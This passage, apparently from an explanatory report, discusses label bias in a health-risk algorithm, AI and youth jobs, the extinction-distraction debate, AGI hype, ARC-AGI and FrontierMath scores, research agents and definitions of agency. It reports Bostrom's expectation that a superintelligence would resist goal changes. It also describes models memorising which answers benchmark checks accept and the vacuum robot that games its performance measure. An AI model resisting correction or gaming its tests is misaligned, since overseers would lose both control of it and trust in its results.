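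Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other costs $7,200 because she misses appointments. A program that predicts cost perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, making her less likely to get help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as an example of label bias, because the developers had labelled each patient in the training data with a cost, although the hospital cared about need. Ordinary test data would not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted cost well.

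To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the same kind of data but with different labels. They then looked at the patients who scored in each program's top 3 percent.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
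| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the total illness but less of the total cost.

The study's more often cited figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The increase measures how unequal the original scores were, but it probably exaggerates what a better program could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a program would have to predict.

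Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. Giving a person the final decision is therefore a weak safeguard if that person mainly sees patients the software has picked out.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Together they tried a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the system largely unchanged, and this cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

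*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's analysis makes it unlikely that the problem was specific to that centre, but it does not show how common the problem is in other products. The 84 percent figure comes from a test on existing data, and the better version was still planned for a future release when the study appeared.

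Obermeyer and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a convenient measurement stands in for something harder to measure. Police data records the crimes officers notice, so a program trained on that data will partly predict where officers have been looking. Supervisors' ratings reflect their prejudices as well as the quality of an employee's work, and credit scores reflect unequal pay.

Bostrom and Russell fear a similar mistake in the objectives of far more capable machines. The health-care algorithm did nothing to prevent people from changing its label, whereas Bostrom expects a superintelligence to resist any change to its goals. The case supports the claim that objectives are easy to get wrong, but it is not evidence about whether a more capable machine would resist correction.

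### The gap in jobs for young workers

Harm from systems in use is not always this easy to trace. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University updated their research on AI and employment in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Exposed jobs are those in which AI can do or help with many of the tasks.

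The figure compares groups, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these workers lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Employers could produce this gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

A rival explanation is remote work. Most AI-exposed jobs involve working at a computer, and many people can do them from home. Beginners learn much by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the work. The same occupations would then lose young workers even if AI had no effect.

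Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at jobs to which only one of them applies. If AI is responsible, the gap should appear in AI-exposed jobs that people have to do on site. If remote work is responsible, it should also appear in jobs that people can do from home but where AI is of little use. In the first version of their study, in 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reported that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. That makes remote work less convincing as the only cause, but both could contribute. The share due to each matters for policy, because retraining would do little for young people whose main problem is that nobody is in the office to teach them.

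This case also weakens the claim that present harms need no forecast. Researchers can measure today's gap without one, but a government deciding how much to spend on retraining has to guess whether the gap will grow. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that disputes about jobs, like disputes about extinction, came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from disagreement about current facts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but their arguments differed on whether displaced workers would find new ones without government help.

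Arguments about extinction were the most sharply opposed. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from guests on one podcast, the two contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs about extinction and 37 percent of pairs about jobs. These guests are not a fair sample of expert opinion, but the difference makes sense, because someone can believe that AI will destroy some jobs and create others, but not that humanity will both survive and go extinct.

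### The distraction argument

Many people who care about present harms also think that talk of extinction makes those harms worse. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other statements of the view. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru suspects that people who have invested heavily in AI companies are creating a diversion. Thorstad adds that politicians can use distant dangers to draw attention away from their failure to deal with current ones.

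Swoboda and colleagues turned these complaints into an argument with explicit premises, which amount to the following:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies direct public debate towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
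5. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does now.

They reject most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Executives in other industries were influential without predicting the end of the world, and tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

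Their case against the premise about companies is weaker. They cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, and infer that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could silence its staff about today's products while its executives talk publicly about the distant future. They also note that Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. A company has to respond to such an embarrassment, so its response is weak evidence of which risks it would prefer to discuss.

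The final premise matters most, because it assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that total attention can grow. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches, had risen or held steady while worry about extinction spread, and AI ethics organisations kept receiving funding. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

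Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, so readers may want to check the examples. A larger problem is that examples cannot settle the matter. Newsom's record shows that a governor can deal with deepfakes during the debate about extinction, but not what he would have done without that debate.

A milder argument that doesn't rely on distraction is that superintelligence may not need a separate research programme. Most routes to disaster depend on human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation, which people have good reason to correct anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need to study the extreme cases to know which weaknesses would be fatal, and that researchers could each act sensibly and still create something dangerous together. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, but the argument still gives a reason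 to fund work that helps in both ordinary and extreme cases, such as independent audits.

### What surveys can and cannot test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction argument. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

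The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought these harms more likely than catastrophe.

One result, from the second experiment, suggested distraction, but it is poor evidence. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about three would appear to succeed by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the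 opposite direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and says the study shows that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments do not justify that conclusion, because they show only that reading a few headlines does not make people care less about present harms. Years of such headlines might have a different effect.

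Ratings also differ from money and time because they are not scarce. A participant can give two dangers nine points each, whereas a dollar that a foundation spends on one danger is no longer available for the other. *Nature* and Thorstad worried mainly about companies and governments, and no survey of the public can show how a legislature would otherwise have used its time.

Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI and devotes four to catastrophic risk. If it would have held ten hearings anyway, all on present harms, then present harms lost four hearings. If it would have held only five, all on present harms, and concern about catastrophe persuaded it to hold ten, then present harms gained one. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare hearings over time or between similar legislatures, and they could compare foundations' grants in the same way. Neither Hoes and Gilardi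 nor Swoboda and colleagues attempted this, so the distraction argument remains largely untested in legislatures and foundations, where it is most plausible.

Warnings about extinction may not be distracting the public from the harms of AI systems already in use. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign on or study the future of technology, write that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If extinction does not hold the public's attention, it is unlikely to be displacing many other concerns, though it could still do so among officials and donors.

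### AGI as a sales pitch

Ng blamed hype for distorting priorities, and some critics think the hype is part of the business. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which promises something soon and so often leads to disappointment within a few years, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Without a date, the promise is almost impossible to check, and investors can stay excited for much longer.

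In this account, the lack of an agreed definition of AGI helps companies raise money, because one investor can imagine a scientist and another a tireless office worker, and both can fund the same company. Warnings that the technology might end the world can attract investment as promises do, because they imply that it is powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors who claim to be protecting humanity's future can present enormous gambles as a moral duty, and themselves as better guardians of the technology than elected governments.

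Nvidia's Huang gave a good example of this vagueness when he used his own narrow definition to declare that AGI had arrived. The broader theory is harder to test because it relies on statements by industry leaders, which don't show why investors paid. Investors might have backed OpenAI because its products were selling, even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI.

A claim can also be true even if it serves someone's interest. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Bostrom published his warning before OpenAI existed, and Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Neither man fits the description of an executive promoting a product, though their sincerity doesn't make them right.

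The criticism is most useful as a reason to discount what companies say about themselves. Greg Brockman's estimate of how close OpenAI is to AGI deserves little weight on its own, while METR's tests deserve more because outsiders designed them. The criticism is also a reason to prefer claims that could be proved wrong, such as the one Kurzweil has bet on for 2029, to promises of a transformation without a date or a definition.

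## What tests show about generalisation to new problems

A test of generalisation needs problems that are new to the system being tested, and these have become hard to find. Language models are trained on much of the internet, and their developers can produce practice material for almost any published test. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that researchers were measuring the wrong thing by scoring AI systems on skill.

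### Intelligence as efficient learning

Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also have worked for other things. A chess program may instead depend on rules its programmers wrote, or on millions of practice games, and neither would help it play bridge. In Chollet's view, developers can get a program to almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data.

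He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

Contribution to intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it started learning. Experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest program that succeeds on the practice problems would supply. It ranges from 0, when the final test only repeats the practice problems, to 1. The full formula averages the result over many tasks, giving more weight to those people value.

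Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so an ordinary test of skill would rate them equal. The first needed experience of 0.2 to get there, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 1.5. The second needed 0.8, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.6.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and no general method can find that length. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should state what knowledge a test assumes, limit practice, and use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. The developers matter because a program can solve a puzzle it has never seen by using a rule its programmer wrote after studying that puzzle.

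One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet did not claim more than that. He wanted a definition that researchers could use, and he published a set of puzzles with it.

### From puzzles to games without instructions

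The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which its organisers now call ARC-AGI-1, contains 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the left-hand grid of every pair into the right-hand one.

Suppose the left grid of the first pair has a red shape above a blue square, and in the right grid the red shape has moved down three cells and touches the square. The rule could be to move red down three cells, or to move red towards blue until they touch. In the second pair, the blue square is to the left of the red shape and the red shape moves left, so the rule can't be to move down three cells. The solver gets a new grid without its answer grid. It has to choose the size of the answer grid and colour every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The puzzles use no language and assume only very basic knowledge, such as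 counting and the fact that objects persist.

In 2020 the best contest entry solved 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, mainly by trying huge numbers of short programs. Over the next four years developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score rose only to about 34 percent, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues recount in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88 percent, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, so it could adapt to a puzzle while working on it.

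ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. In one example, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. If the rectangle with two holes is green, the solver has to colour every other shape with two holes green. Chollet and colleagues tried the puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved. People typically needed two or three minutes and got 66 percent of the answers right. The best models scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to mean anything. By July 2026 the top score was 92.5 percent.

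ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games, most of which the organisers keep private. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and has to find out by experimenting. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

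A program can complete many levels of such games without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that kept a map of every screen it had reached and systematically tried actions it had not yet used. It learned nothing, but it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of the test, far more than agents built on language models.

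The scoring therefore penalises wasted moves. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed by the number the AI used, and square the result. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels also count for more. An AI that finished only the first three of five levels, using twice as many actions as the human each time, would score 10 percent for the game.

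| Test | Date | System and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Top model | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, minimal set-up | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The organisers say that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the condition for accepting it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for the scores in the table.

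### One model with two scores

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same games in the same month. The main difference is the harness, which is the software around a model in a test, such as its memory and tools.

With the Standard harness, a model has to write down anything it will need later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this had hurt an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

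The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra the same two features, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how much they matter. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter, 34 points above its best result without it. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which was misleading because the older model had used the Standard harness.

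The most likely explanation for the gap is that Astra works out the rules and the adapter lets it keep what it has worked out. The software around Astra probably didn't do the generalising, because the adapter contains no advice about the games. Harnesses that do contain useful strategies also tend to help unevenly. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation found that it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0.0 on another. Astra did almost perfectly across the whole private set that ARC Prize used.

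Whether to count that memory as part of the system depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since nobody erased the human players' thoughts after each move, and Chollet's definition of intelligence includes memory. But someone forced to rely on notes would take care to write down what they needed, and Astra did this only moderately well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

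ARC Prize still calls the result a major milestone. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

They don't call Astra AGI, which they define as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are a narrow sample of such skills. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. When ARC Prize launched the test, it also said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

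Measuring efficiency in actions also leaves out money. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The action count starts when the game does, so it also excludes everything Astra learned in training, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula.

### Mathematics and open-ended research

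FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics with unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch said the set could no longer distinguish between the best models.

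The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected it in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A model can't get credit for the right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the rise. They can't explain most of it, because even if 42 percent of Tier 4 was faulty at the start, the best model of 2025 also failed nearly all of the problems without errors.

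*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the research process than solving a problem someone else has posed. The study took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then marked the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

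The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical help they needed was a patch for a bug in the harness. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to.

The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, and the authors rejected both. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was meant to design a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. After several attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no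 useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who marked that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents also made little use of criticism. The AI reviewers available to them raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way, except that this agent used its whole budget in about two days.

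Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. But the reviewers complained about basic faults, such as unsupported conclusions, which a difference in taste would not explain. A more serious limitation is that the models are older than Astra, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can change in a few months.

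OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem in mathematics since the 1970s. If that is right, the same model can solve such a problem and still fail to design a convincing experiment.

### How scores mislead

Some tests are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16 percent of the whole set, so a model could solve every problem correctly and still score only about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. There is no reason to expect the increase in scores from leaked problems to cancel out the decrease from faulty checks.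 A model that scores well above 84 percent may have memorised which solutions the checks accept.

Keeping problems secret does not fully solve this. Four ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 hidden puzzles, and entrants received about 10,000 scores based on them. Each score revealed a little about what worked on those particular puzzles.

Developers can also train for a type of test without seeing the hidden questions. A model can invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check its answers and learn from the correct ones, millions of times. The hidden puzzles will then resemble something it has practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colours in its reasoning, although it was given the grids as numbers and the instructions did not mention ARC or say which number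 stood for which colour.

A narrow system can also get a respectable score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, describes a network with 7 million weights that solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1. The network was far smaller than a typical language model and had learned puzzles rather than language. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2 from 3.0 to 92.5 percent therefore reflects both better reasoning and more practice, and nobody outside the laboratories can determine how much each contributed.

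ARC-AGI-3 gives developers less to train on than earlier versions did, because the organisers published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the private ones different. Astra's result is therefore better evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation than any score on those versions. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games, and nobody could tell from the score.

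Even a sound score is an average, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed. Users can learn to avoid tasks at which a model always fails, like those METR found for GPT-5. But a model that scores 90 percent might fail at random one time in ten. If a job has ten steps that all have to go right, that model will finish it correctly only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Kirgis and colleagues note that leading models are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded, so users can't rely on them to flag their own mistakes.

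### Turning a definition of AGI into a score

If each test is too narrow, researchers can combine many. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across cognitive tasks. Bengio and Marcus were both co-authors, although they have often disagreed about neural networks.

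The group took its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of human intelligence tests. The ten abilities include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed, and each contributes up to 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

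The scores on the ten items are more informative than the total. A system could score 90 percent while being unable to remember anything from one day to the next, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. It could also do so with no ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, because that is only one of the ten items. The 57 percent total, like Greg Brockman's estimate for OpenAI, does not imply a date.

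Six years earlier, Chollet had argued that tests of AI should not treat the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list as a strict template, because psychologists still argue about it and it may be too closely tied to human minds. He also warned that adding more tasks to a test doesn't make it a measure of general ability if developers know the tasks in advance. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, so a few tests can help predict their untested abilities, but the research agents show that this inference can fail badly for machines.

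Critics can also challenge the equal weights. Nothing in psychology makes hearing exactly as important as mathematics, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would call this another value judgement that looks like a technical choice. Still, the score is explicit enough for critics to recalculate it with other weights, which they can't do with Brockman's estimate.

### Which predictions have suffered

The simplest argument that human-level AI is far away was that systems based on neural networks cannot cope with anything unlike their training data. That argument no longer holds. In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique could meaningfully approach ARC. He was right about the methods of the time, and making language models larger was not enough to get them far on the puzzles. But developers overcame the problem by training the same kind of network to reason, without adding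 the built-in symbols that Marcus recommended. Astra then learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which is hard to explain if such systems only repeat what they have seen.

A narrower version of the argument still holds, because human-level generalisation also requires learning from comparable experience, and Astra had far more training than any person. None of these tests measures how much of that training it needed. Roitblat's point about who frames the problem also still holds, since the agents in the research study could run experiments but could not judge which were worth running.

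The results are also a problem for the other side. Chollet speculated in 2019 that a machine with human-level skill at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he warned that he might be entirely wrong. Machines now solve his original puzzles about as well as people do, but they have not obviously gained that broad ability. This weakens any direct inference from a perfect score on a hard test to AGI, including OpenAI's suggestion that Astra had brought AGI within reach. It also weakens forecasts that take a trend measured on tasks a program can check, such as the trend in METR's time horizons, and extend it to all intellectual work.

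The ARC Prize Foundation offers an explanation that fits most of this evidence. In its view, reasoning models can automate a field when they already have enough knowledge of it and their answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics, programming and grid puzzles meet both conditions, but research design does not meet the second. If this explanation is complete, AI will advance field by field, as fast as companies can build ways to check the work, and there may be no single date on which it becomes general.

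Astra's success in games it had not seen suggests that this may be too pessimistic. The obvious next step is to give Astra, or a later model, an unpublished research question under the same conditions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers. If the authors start accepting the results, the far camp will lose its best current evidence about open-ended work. If they keep rejecting the results while every other score approaches 100 percent, it will be much harder to argue that more of the same training is enough.

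## What makes an AI system an agent

The programs behind the two rejected research papers planned and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Most AI researchers would call such programs agents. Jaeger, in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, would replace the term "AI agent" with "algorithm". The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "agent". But they also disagree about what programs can do and how far people control them, and changing the vocabulary would not settle that.

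### The textbook agent

The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has described the field in terms of agents since its first edition in 1995. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) cites that edition's definition, which counts as an agent anything that people can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors, such as wheels or a gripper, to act on them.

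A later edition defines a rational agent, which chooses the action it can expect to do best by some measure of performance, given what it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in:

Chosen action = the action *a* with the highest E(performance | percepts so far, built-in knowledge, *a*)

E stands for the expected value, an average weighted by probability. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has an 80 percent chance of finding 10 grams of dust in the kitchen and is certain to find 6 grams in the bedroom. If its performance is measured by dust collected, the kitchen is worth 8 grams on average and the bedroom 6, so a rational robot goes to the kitchen. It could score higher by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the dust again. Russell and Norvig use this example to warn designers against choosing a measure carelessly.

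This account lets engineers describe a chess program, a robot and a person in the same terms, without any claim about minds. It is much less useful for deciding which systems are agents, because it can describe almost anything with an input and an output. It also leaves open whose goal the agent pursues, and computer scientists have disagreed about that for decades. Of the seven definitions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, one from 1997 requires an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", while one from 1999 requires only that it meet its "design objectives".

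### Behaviour that would adapt

Dennett wanted AI to remain a tool, but his account of agency, which he called the intentional stance, was undemanding. On this account, a system is an agent when it is useful to explain its behaviour by a goal. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves without knowing the code, by asking what a good player who wanted to win would do.

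Some things serve a goal by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed for the purpose, but it is not trying to. If the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. By contrast, a company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

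For Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. If it chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent.

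| | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the left 90 percent of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75 percent of the time | 30% | 70% |

After enough trials, a real mouse would switch to choosing left in both altered set-ups. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do as well as the real one in the original set-up, but it would keep turning right in the altered ones. To tell such systems apart, researchers have to change the consequences of a system's actions, let it find out, and see whether its behaviour changes too.

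By this test a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They take the same view of reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces generally does not adapt once training is over, so the policy itself is generally not an agent.

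Language models make it harder to test whether a system changes its policy in response to new conditions. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but its output depends on all the text in its context, so it can respond to new conditions in the middle of a task, as Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Whether Astra passes the test depends on whether "policy" means its behaviour in one game or the rule that produces its behaviour in all of them. A sceptic could take the second meaning and say that Astra's policy never changed, because a single fixed rule turned everything it had seen into its next move, but the same would be true of a person whose brain worked by fixed laws.

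### Goals of its own

Jaeger takes a much stricter standard from biology. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats, assembles them into working parts, and controls what passes through its membrane. This keeps the cell in existence, a goal that nobody gave it. The cell also has to behave in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food and away from poison. Jaeger calls this combination natural agency. It requires no thought or intention, so bacteria have it.

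In his view, a program has none of this because other people supply its instructions, objective, data and computer. He accepts that programs can have purposes, select tasks without direct human intervention, and contain models of the physical world, but he says they always act on behalf of someone else. He considers setting one's own goals part of general intelligence, which is one reason he thinks current methods are extremely unlikely to produce AGI. If anyone ever creates it, he expects that to happen in a biological laboratory.

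Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, also denies that AI systems have agency, but for different reasons. He thinks agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. A bacterium would fail most of these conditions, so Rehak and Jaeger disagree about whether most living things have agency, though they agree that software does not. They also disagree about whether AI systems have internal representations, which Rehak says they lack entirely.

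Jaeger's distinction is real, but it mainly concerns where a goal comes from and whom it serves. A guard dog is a natural agent, but it may attack a burglar to carry out its owner's wishes rather than to protect itself, and the burglar is in the same danger either way. For anyone a system might harm, how effectively it pursues a goal matters more than who gave it the goal. The goal's origin matters more when deciding whether the system has interests of its own, or whom to blame.

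### Agency by degrees

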